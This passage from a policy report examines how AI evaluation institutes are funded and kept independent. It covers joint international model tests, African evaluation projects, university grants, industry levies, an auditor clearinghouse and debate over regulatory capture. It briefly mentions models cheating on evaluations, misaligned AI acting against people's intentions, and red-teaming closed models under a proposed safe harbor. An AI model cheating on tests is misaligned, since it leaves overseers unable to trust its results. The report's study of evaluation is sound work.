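| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Input on analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led and ran models | Language work |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not recorded | Supplied a cyber test, language work | Wrote new tasks and ran models |
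| South Korea | Not recorded | Language work | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Input on analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not recorded | Language work | Language work |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Language work | Wrote new tasks, language work |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 test, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Canada, a wealthy country, didn't run models in any exercise either, so national wealth can't fully explain which institutes did. Adan and colleagues accept that Kenya or Canada may have preferred to specialise in languages and analysis.

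### Taking part without control

Adan and colleagues ask four questions about an evaluation:

- Power: who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computers, data, money and access to models?
- Access: on what terms can the evaluator use these resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: is the test rigorous enough, and does it fit the place where people will use the AI?
- Independence: can the evaluator choose what to test, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval?

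The question about power has two parts because one organisation may design a test while another controls the resources needed to run it. Adan and colleagues applied the questions to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, including Kenya's part in two of the joint tests. In four projects, outsiders controlled the resources and all or most of the design. In five, African researchers controlled the design but not the resources, or did only desk research. In the other three, they controlled the design and at least some of the resources.

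The first group includes a Spanish study of software that reads ultrasound scans of unborn babies. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and researchers in Spain analyzed them all. The researchers used a single ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why the hospitals did none of the analysis.

Uhura, a test in six African languages, belongs to the second group. A community of African researchers designed it but ran it partly on free credits from OpenAI, whose models it tested. Several of its authors also worked for OpenAI.

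Only two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation grant that paid for about 20 hours on advanced chips. A team at South African universities tested how well models recognise opinions in tweets, using the universities' own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. African researchers who controlled only the design of a project had partial independence at most.

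Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also treat a foundation grant, but not a company's free credits, as a resource the evaluator controls, although both run out. The distinction is still reasonable, since a company can withdraw its credits halfway through, and its own model may be the one being tested. Twelve projects are too few to show how common each arrangement is, and public documents may leave out some of what the smaller partners did.

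### Building, sharing or buying

A smaller country building its own capacity needs a permanent team, a multi-year mandate and dedicated computing power. Kenya has the first two. The computing need not be expensive if the country starts with open-weight models. Early access to closed models is harder to get, because developers can ignore a small market more easily than they can ignore the EU.

Sharing the work costs less, but a country that only translates and checks answers can't repeat the test when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models. Each should also have written terms lasting several years, automated scores checked in its own language, and the right to publish separately and reuse the tests. On the public record, Kenya's role in the 2025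 agent test met none of these conditions in full. The European medicines network shows that countries can share more of the work, because its national teams write whole assessments for one another.

Buying assessments takes the fewest staff, but the government still needs a few people who can specify the work, recognise a weak test and rerun the tests later. The contract has to give the government the tests as well as the report. At the EU's prices, a contract covering one kind of risk costs between €1.2 million and €2 million. The buyer influences how thorough the work is. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, assessed 13 AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with Germany's development agency. Eticas adapted its method to the agency's programme, and it doesn't count the assessments as audits because its checks were lighter than in its full audits.

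Most small countries would probably do best to build a small team for their own languages and local risks, which foreign institutes have little reason to study closely. They could share or buy tests for weapons and advanced cyber attacks, because those tests need rare specialists and secure facilities. Kenya already has its ten fraud tasks, and could rerun them whenever a new model comes out if it had its own computing power and access to models.

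## Universities: grants, computing power and trained people

Government institutes get many of their staff and methods from universities. AISI says the taskforce it grew out of recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge in its first 11 weeks. Universities can also do research that doesn't suit a government test team, which has to report on the next model within weeks and keep some findings secret. Public funders pay for some of this research, but mostly through short grants. Academics also still need AI companies' help to test the best models.

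### What universities add

For several years developers showed how much their models knew with a test called MMLU, which has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2024 a team led from the University of Edinburgh checked 5,700 of the questions by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* and estimated that about 6.5% of the whole test was faulty. Some official answers were wrong, and some questions had two right answers. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors. Even a model that knew everything would lose marks on such questions, and when the best models are a point or two apart, these errors can decide which comes first. The team published a corrected set, MMLU-Redux, and developers began reporting scores on it.

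The team could do this because MMLU was public. An institute that keeps its questions secret to keep them out of training data loses this kind of correction. It could recover some of that benefit by letting a few academics check the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

Universities can also take on questions that need years of work. To find out whether chatbots make pupils worse at writing, for example, researchers would have to follow similar pupils with and without chatbots through several years of school. AISI worked with Oxford and other universities to study how chatbots persuade people. Nearly 77,000 people took part, but each had only a short conversation, so the study can't show how years of such conversations affect someone's politics.

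Academics can criticise a test without much equipment, but they need computing power and model access to replace it. A team at the Kenyan organisation Qhala criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, and proposed alternatives. Adan and colleagues point out that the team couldn't put these into practice without resources that others controlled.

University results also tend to arrive after developers have decided to release a model. None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to an unreleased model. The delay matters less for studies of social effects, which can't start until people use the product.

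### Where the grant money goes

The main public funders in Britain and the US report their total spending on AI research, but these totals don't show how much goes to assessment research.

| Programme | Money | Awards | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Systemic Safety Grants | At most £4 million | 20, of up to £200,000 | Protecting services such as finance and healthcare from AI failures |
| AISI's Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Open questions in AI safety and security |
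| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60, of £50,000 to £1 million | Making AI act as people intend |
| UK Research and Innovation's AI funding | £1,584 million over four years | Various | Building and using AI, with safety as one part |
| US National Science Foundation's AI funding | Over $700 million a year | Various | Basic research, AI in science, social and economic effects |

AISI's three programmes are the closest to assessment. The Systemic Safety Grants came first and drew more than 300 applications, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The Challenge Fund's £5 million total, reported in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, would pay for 25 projects at the maximum award or 100 at the minimum. Applicants could propose new evaluations, among other things, but the fund's terms set no minimum share for them.

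The Challenge Fund, which closed to applications on 1 August 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025), was quick by government standards. The timetable in the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Grants* adds up to eight to ten weeks from application to decision. However, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. A university can cover the costs until it is paid, but a small non-profit may struggle to.

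The Alignment Project is much larger. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs it with money from other governments, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of those submitted. The grants averaged £450,000.

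Probably only a small part of the £27 million pays for assessment research. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* seeks ways to prevent harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists tests for misalignment as one area the Alignment Project would fund, but most of the awards described in detail are for other work. One pays economists at Yale and MIT to study rules and incentives for AI systems. Another pays for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The institute has published the full list of awards, so someone could classify them and calculate the share.

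UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, has far more money. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* shows its targeted AI funding rising from £244 million in 2026/27 to £524 million in 2029/30. £452 million of the four-year total will support companies. One of the six priorities in UKRI's AI strategy is responsible and trustworthy AI, which includes research on assurance, safety and bias. UKRI gives no figure for any of the six, so the share for assessment can't be determined.

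The unknown share of UKRI's AI money that goes to assessment research matters more than the size of any AISI grant programme. A 5% share would be £79 million, about a third of AISI's ordinary budget for the same four years, while a 1% share would be £16 million.

At least some of the UKRI money pays for assessment methods. UK RAi, a university programme on responsible AI, lists assurance methods among its results. By contrast, two new labs led by Oxford and University College London will get up to £60 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total funding, to make AI cheaper and more efficient (Computer Weekly, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*).

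In the US, the National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main funder of basic research in universities. NSF's *Super Intelligence* says that its AI spending includes research on the economic and social effects of AI, but doesn't say how much NSF spends on it. In 2023 NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects on safe AI, partly with philanthropic money. That year NSF and NIST also awarded $20 million over five years to a University of Maryland-led institute that studies how to design, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI.

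This funding is now uncertain. NSF had about $8.8 billion in each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the Trump administration requested $4.0 billion for 2027, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). If AI funding were cut in proportion, it would fall from $700 million to about $320 million. The cut might be smaller, because AI is a priority for the administration. Congress had not settled the budget by late November, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

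A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that his computer science department had limited recruitment to three graduate researchers because it lacked money. The limit began in 2024, so the proposed cut can't have caused it, but a further cut would make recruitment harder.

### Training evaluators

Research grants also pay to train the people whom institutes later hire. Eastern Eye's *UK launches two AI research labs with £60m backing* reports that the new labs at Oxford and University College London will each get £2 million to recruit at least 10 doctoral students, or up to £200,000 per student. If a doctorate takes four years, that is up to £50,000 a year, about a fifth of what the Institute for Progress allows for one CAISI employee. Students can't replace experienced testers and may join AI companies afterwards, but the supply of testers won't grow without training.

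General AI training won't be enough to prepare evaluators. UKRI says it wants at least 90% of the doctoral students it funds to have access to relevant AI training in 2026/27. This training is mainly meant to help them use AI in their own subjects. An evaluator also needs to know how to design a test, estimate its margin of error and notice when a model has cheated. A funder could pay for doctorates in these skills and include a few months at an institute, where students would see the problems testers face.

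### Computing power and access to models

Britain and the US both give academics some free computing power. Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips, and British researchers can apply to use it. UKRI says it is spending up to £250 million on cloud computing for researchers and £36 million on Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge. It has set aside another £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In the US, the National AI Research Resource pilot, which NSF leads, gives researchers data, models and time on government and company computers.

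These machines are large compared with what many evaluations need. A university team running an open-weight model on eight chips, day and night, for four weeks would use 5,376 chip-hours, or about one hour of Isambard-AI's full capacity. The Ugandan speech recognition study that used 20 chip-hours would have needed about 13 seconds of it. But evaluators have to compete for time with people who train models, and they need engineers to set up the software.

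Supercomputers don't help with closed models, which academics normally have to pay to use unless the developer gives them free credits. The hypothetical network test described earlier took 2,400 runs. If each run used $20 of model usage, the test would cost $48,000, about 18% of the largest Challenge Fund award. At $100 a run, it would cost $240,000, about 90% of the award. The same award would cover about 111 days of AI use by one person at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher.

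Many academics therefore rely on companies. AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages, used credits from two providers. IrokoBench, another African test, used five short-term sources, each with its own application and end date. Even the AI Security Institute's grant programme offered computing power from Amazon, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. When the US pilot began in 2024, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects.

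Credits from an AI company make it possible to do research that would otherwise be too expensive, but the company can stop them. It can also suspend an account for breaking rules against harmful requests, even though safety testers have to send them. If the company withdraws an old model, nobody outside it can repeat a study of that model. Researchers can avoid losing access to a model by using an open-weight one and keeping a copy, though the results may not apply to the best closed models.

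### Monitoring with project money

Grants work well for questions that a researcher can answer and publish, but poorly for monitoring. Suppose a team wins £200,000 to measure how often doctors accept wrong advice from a chatbot. If each annual measurement costs £100,000, the money runs out after two, which is too few to show whether a change is a trend.

All 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues examined relied on time-limited resources. They argue that even successful projects don't by themselves let a team track models through updates or build up experience over several years. Academic incentives add to the problem, because researchers usually get more credit for inventing a test than for rerunning an old one.

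Funders can also change their plans. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said applications for the next round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. In *The Alignment Project*, AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A research group that had kept someone on in the hope of a second award would have had to find the money elsewhere.

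### Longer funding, secondments and legal protection

Adan and colleagues want governments and international bodies to give institutions several years of funding, their own computing power and authority over what they study. Britain already does much of this for research on building AI. The new labs at Oxford and University College London have six years of funding and access to computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. A lab of the same size for assessment research would cost up to £5 million a year, about a twelfth of AISI's ordinary budget.

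Such a centre could still drift towards the research that is easiest to publish. The funder could prevent this by reserving part of the money for maintaining agreed measurements, software and old models. The FDA's university centres of regulatory science are a precedent, and Singapore's national institute is based at a university.

Secondments, in which a university lends a researcher to a government body, can help academics get access to unreleased AI models. Under a 1970 American law, an academic can work at a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension, and remain a university employee. A seconded academic could test an unreleased model and return with a better idea of which methods the agency lacks. But confidentiality rules might prevent the academic from publishing the most interesting results, and the university would have to find someone else to teach the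 academic's classes.

A bipartisan Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would instead bring together some government facilities for testing. NIST, the Department of Energy and NSF would run testbeds to evaluate what AI systems can and can't do, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The testbeds would help most with open-weight models, because testing closed ones would still require their developers' consent.

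Academics who test closed models without an invitation also need protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the paper suggests that developers let trusted bodies such as universities vet applicants. This would also make it harder for a company to turn away its critics. Developers could introduce a voluntary promise quickly, but they could also withdraw it after an embarrassing study, so a law would protect researchers better.

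## Who pays and who controls the findings

Any funder can withdraw its support, but funders differ in why they might do so and in what they want from the assessor. A permanent assessment body could draw on five sources:

| Source | Who can cut it | How it grows with the workload | Pressure on the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Ministers and the legislature | Only when they vote for more | To avoid embarrassing the government |
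| Fee per model | Developers, by submitting fewer models | In step with the number of models | To work fast and keep applicants happy |
| Levy on the industry | The legislature; it also shrinks if the industry does | With companies' revenue | To satisfy the companies that pay most |
| Company contributions in kind | The company | When the company offers more | To stay on good terms with the supplier |
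| Philanthropy | Donors | When donors choose | To study what donors care about |

Taxes can pay for work that no developer would choose to fund, such as measuring harm to people who aren't its customers. But funding can stay flat while the work grows, as CAISI's appropriation did for three years. Tax funding also doesn't protect the work from the government, as the halt to CAISI's publications showed.

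Fees and levies leave politicians with a good deal of power as well, as they have at the American nuclear regulator.

### Charging for each model

The Institute for Progress estimated that an "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million a year. If that paid for testing 15 models, roughly the number AISI tests in a year, a fee of $5.6 million per model would cover the budget. If developers submitted only ten models, fees would bring in $56 million, but CAISI would still need most of its staff. If they submitted 30, fees would bring in $168 million, although the testing should cost only about $105 million.

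A better design would charge $1.4 million per model, the cost of testing one more, and raise the other $63 million through annual fees on developers. The FDA charges drug companies in a similar way.

Developers could avoid a fee on new models by calling a model an update to an old one, so the law would need to define what counts as new. Developers would probably also ask for review deadlines in return for paying, as drug companies did.

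### Raising $84 million from five developers

Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. It was about $35 billion over the 12 months to September, judging by the headcount and revenue per employee in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The example below uses the 12-month figure for Anthropic and invented figures for four other developers.

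| Developer | Yearly revenue | Equal fee | Levy of 0.084% | Levy if Anthropic leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35 billion | $16.8 million | $29.4 million | |
| B | $35 billion | $16.8 million | $29.4 million | $45.2 million |
| C | $20 billion | $16.8 million | $16.8 million | $25.8 million |
| D | $9.5 billion | $16.8 million | $8.0 million | $12.3 million |
| E | $0.5 billion | $16.8 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |

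An equal fee would take 3.4% of developer E's revenue but only 0.05% of Anthropic's. A levy takes the same share of revenue from every company. Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, who would hardly notice a price increase of less than 0.1%.

The largest developers could easily afford either. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so the $84 million is less than half a day of its sales. But it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and had about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing, so it may not always be around to pay.

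If Anthropic failed or moved beyond the law's reach, and the law had fixed the rate, the body would lose $29.4 million, the cost of about 84 staff. If the law had fixed the total instead, the other four developers would have to make up the difference, and B's bill would rise by more than half. Under equal fees, the loss of any one developer would raise each of the others' bills from $16.8 million to $21 million. A reserve fund, or a promise that taxpayers will cover a shortfall for a year, would give the body time to adjust.

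Revenue is also growing so fast that the choice of year matters. A levy normally uses the last full year's accounts, and Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion. At 0.084% it would owe about $3.9 million instead of $29.4 million. A fixed rate would later raise too much money, because Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year and the body couldn't sensibly hire that fast. The law should therefore probably set a total each year and let the rate vary.

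Officials would also have to define AI revenue. Google, for example, builds AI into its search engine and can't easily say how much of its advertising income comes from the AI. Officials could also count the same sale twice when a cloud company resells another developer's model.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Union already has a charge of this kind. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for their own supervision. The European Commission estimates the year's costs and divides them among the services based on their average monthly users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its previous year's worldwide profit, and the other providers cover any shortfall.

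Suppose supervision costs €50 million and three platforms have 300 million, 150 million and 50 million users. They would owe €30 million, €15 million and €5 million. But if the second platform made a loss, it would pay nothing, and the other two would owe about €43 million and €7 million, provided their profits were high enough.

Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court. Meta complained that companies with many users could pay nothing if they made a loss, which left others to pay too much. TikTok said the Commission had counted some people twice because they used both a phone and a laptop.

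In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions themselves instead of in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct this. The Commission therefore kept its funding, but a new AI body might not survive a similar mistake if a court made it refund a year's income.

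Capping a levy at a share of profit would work badly for AI. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of accounting changes in the value of its financial obligations, so it would owe nothing. To raise $84 million under a 0.05% cap, the paying companies would need combined profits of at least $168 billion. Any cap should instead be a share of revenue.

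Counting users would be harder too. One business customer might use a model to serve millions of people, and an AI agent might call the model thousands of times for one person.

### Company credits and charitable money

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, will rely heavily on in-kind contributions. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. At face value, the two companies will supply up to two thirds of the lab's resources.

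The credits' face value probably overstates what the companies are giving up, since running a model costs a developer less than the list price. The lab also can't use credits to pay a virologist's salary. But they would save it a large bill. If 100 researchers used AI at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, £200 million in credits would last them more than four years.

The lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, and company credits raise few problems there. However, the lab will also study biological risks that AI makes worse. If its staff found that an OpenAI model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, they would have to report on one of the lab's main suppliers. Adan and colleagues cite research on how such dependence can discourage awkward findings even without censorship.

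The lab will be an independent non-profit, but the announcement doesn't name its scientific advisers or say how long the credits will last. There are also personal ties, since Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).

The government could reduce the risk by getting each company to commit its credits for several years, with no right to withdraw them because of a finding. The lab could also use public money whenever it tests its suppliers' models. Cash donations are more flexible than credits but create a similar conflict. OpenAI and Microsoft have pledged money to AISI's Alignment Project, according to Capacity, and AISI tests OpenAI's models.

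Philanthropy can avoid this, and Bollinger and colleagues call sustained funding from outside the industry the most useful structural change available for independent monitoring. But the sums are small. The Decoder reported that AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier developers, raised $7.5 million, enough to run a body with an annual budget of $84 million for about a month. Some of AVERI's funding came from employees of AI companies, who may want more oversight of their employers but whose wealth may also depend on them.

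Critics have raised a similar point about METR, which doesn't accept payment from AI companies. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, says that some of METR's money comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This doesn't show that anyone influenced METR's findings, but a public body with a single rich donor would face the same suspicion.

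### Appointments, tests and publication

An assessor's independence depends on the rules that govern it as well as its funding, and the two can be designed separately. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts, judges the Treasury's plans even though the Treasury funds it. A committee of MPs can veto the appointment or dismissal of its chair, and the law requires the office to publish its forecasts. Ministers who dislike a forecast therefore can't easily replace the chair or keep the forecast secret.

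CAISI has no comparable protection for its director or its reports, and the bill that would give it a legal basis would not require it to publish.

Governments and developers can also influence what an institute tests, though this is easier to overlook. A government can do so by earmarking money, as Canada did with its grant for cyber defence, and developers can do so by offering some models and withholding others. To limit this influence, an institute could keep most of its budget for tests it chooses itself and publish a list of the tests that ministers or developers asked for.

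The safest rule for publishing findings is one that everyone accepts before the results exist. For example, an institute might have to publish its main findings within 30 days of a model's release. Developers could ask it to remove trade secrets, and security agencies could ask it to remove instructions for an attack, but neither could change the conclusion. The institute would state how much it had removed and at whose request.

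Industry bodies would need such rules even more. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models before deployment. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American brokers pay for and a federal agency oversees. That authority has thousands of member firms, so it depends little on any one of them, but an AI version might depend on three or four developers for nearly all its income.

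### A clearinghouse to choose the testers

Developers can already spend more on outside evaluation than governments do. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, more than twice the cost of an "equipped" CAISI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Developers that opted in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would assign them a private auditor when they needed an audit. The clearinghouse would accredit these auditors against minimum standards, supervise them and use the fees to support new firms. In US financial auditing, a public body oversees the auditors, but companies still choose which firm audits them.

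Good evidence for the idea comes from another field. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists changed how industrial plants were audited for pollution. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. In the experiment, some plants got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

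The experiment changed several things at once, so the random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. The rechecks were also fairly simple, because a second team could measure the same chimney. An AI clearinghouse would need its own technical staff to rerun some of the auditors' tests. Without them, it could end up responsible for work it no longer understands, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

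The scheme has other likely problems:

- A developer that expects a bad result can simply stay out, and one that gets a bad result can leave and take its fees with it.
- Few organisations can test frontier models, and some will have conflicts of interest, so there may be only one or two left to assign.
- Changing auditors often would protect independence, but each new one would need months to learn the developer's systems, and more people would see its secrets.
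- A developer could still limit what the assigned auditor sees.

The proposal partly responds to recent Supreme Court decisions that, in the federation's view, make federal agencies less expert and less independent. Private auditors would therefore do the technical work. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure, and an administration that wanted a lenient audit could push for one through the officials who assign the auditors.

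Making participation compulsory would solve the first problem on the list, but Congress would have to pass a stronger law. A plan published by Tech Policy Press would bypass government by having a non-profit run a shared fund for independent assessors, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund could start sooner, but companies could leave even more easily.

The FRONTIER Act would also license private verifiers. Supporters, including Fathom in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, want a competitive market in which developers opt in to verification to earn trust and legal clarity. Competition should bring in more testers and better methods. But if developers choose their own verifiers, competition may also reward the most lenient ones, unless the government can revoke licences quickly.

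### Whether developers' calls for oversight are capture

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five rules for frontier developers. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block the training or use of a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

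David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its costs are fixed, so large companies can absorb them but makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* traces this argument to the economist George Stigler, who held that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

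Sacks is right about fixed costs. In the example above, the equal fee hurts only the smallest developer, and a compulsory audit that cost every company the same would too. But most small firms might never face these costs. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that adapts an existing model for hospitals would be far below those thresholds.

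Anthropic expects to replace the computing threshold with one based on what models can do, because dangerous abilities will need less computing over time. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. If the rules eventually covered such models, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

Other parts of the plan don't look like capture. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal rules, and says that companies which follow the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company trying to protect itself would normally want federal rules to replace state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Zvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes both passages and agrees with them. But Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and on copying the outputs of American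 models. Whatever they do for safety, these measures would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. The threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful without much bureaucracy. However, a court can usually act only after someone has been hurt, and a very large disaster could cost more than any company could pay. The victim must also show what the model did and whether the developer was careless, which is difficult without independent tests and records.

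Some critics think the plan asks too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Zvi doubts that the required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use.

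Who pays the testers and who picks them are better guides to the dispute than Amodei's motives, which can't settle it because a rule can help Anthropic and still protect the public. The charge of capture is strongest against the proposal in Anthropic's June framework that each developer hire its own independent evaluator. The charge would be much weaker if a levy on revenue paid for the tests and a public body chose the testers, because small companies would pay little and Anthropic would have no say in who examined its models.
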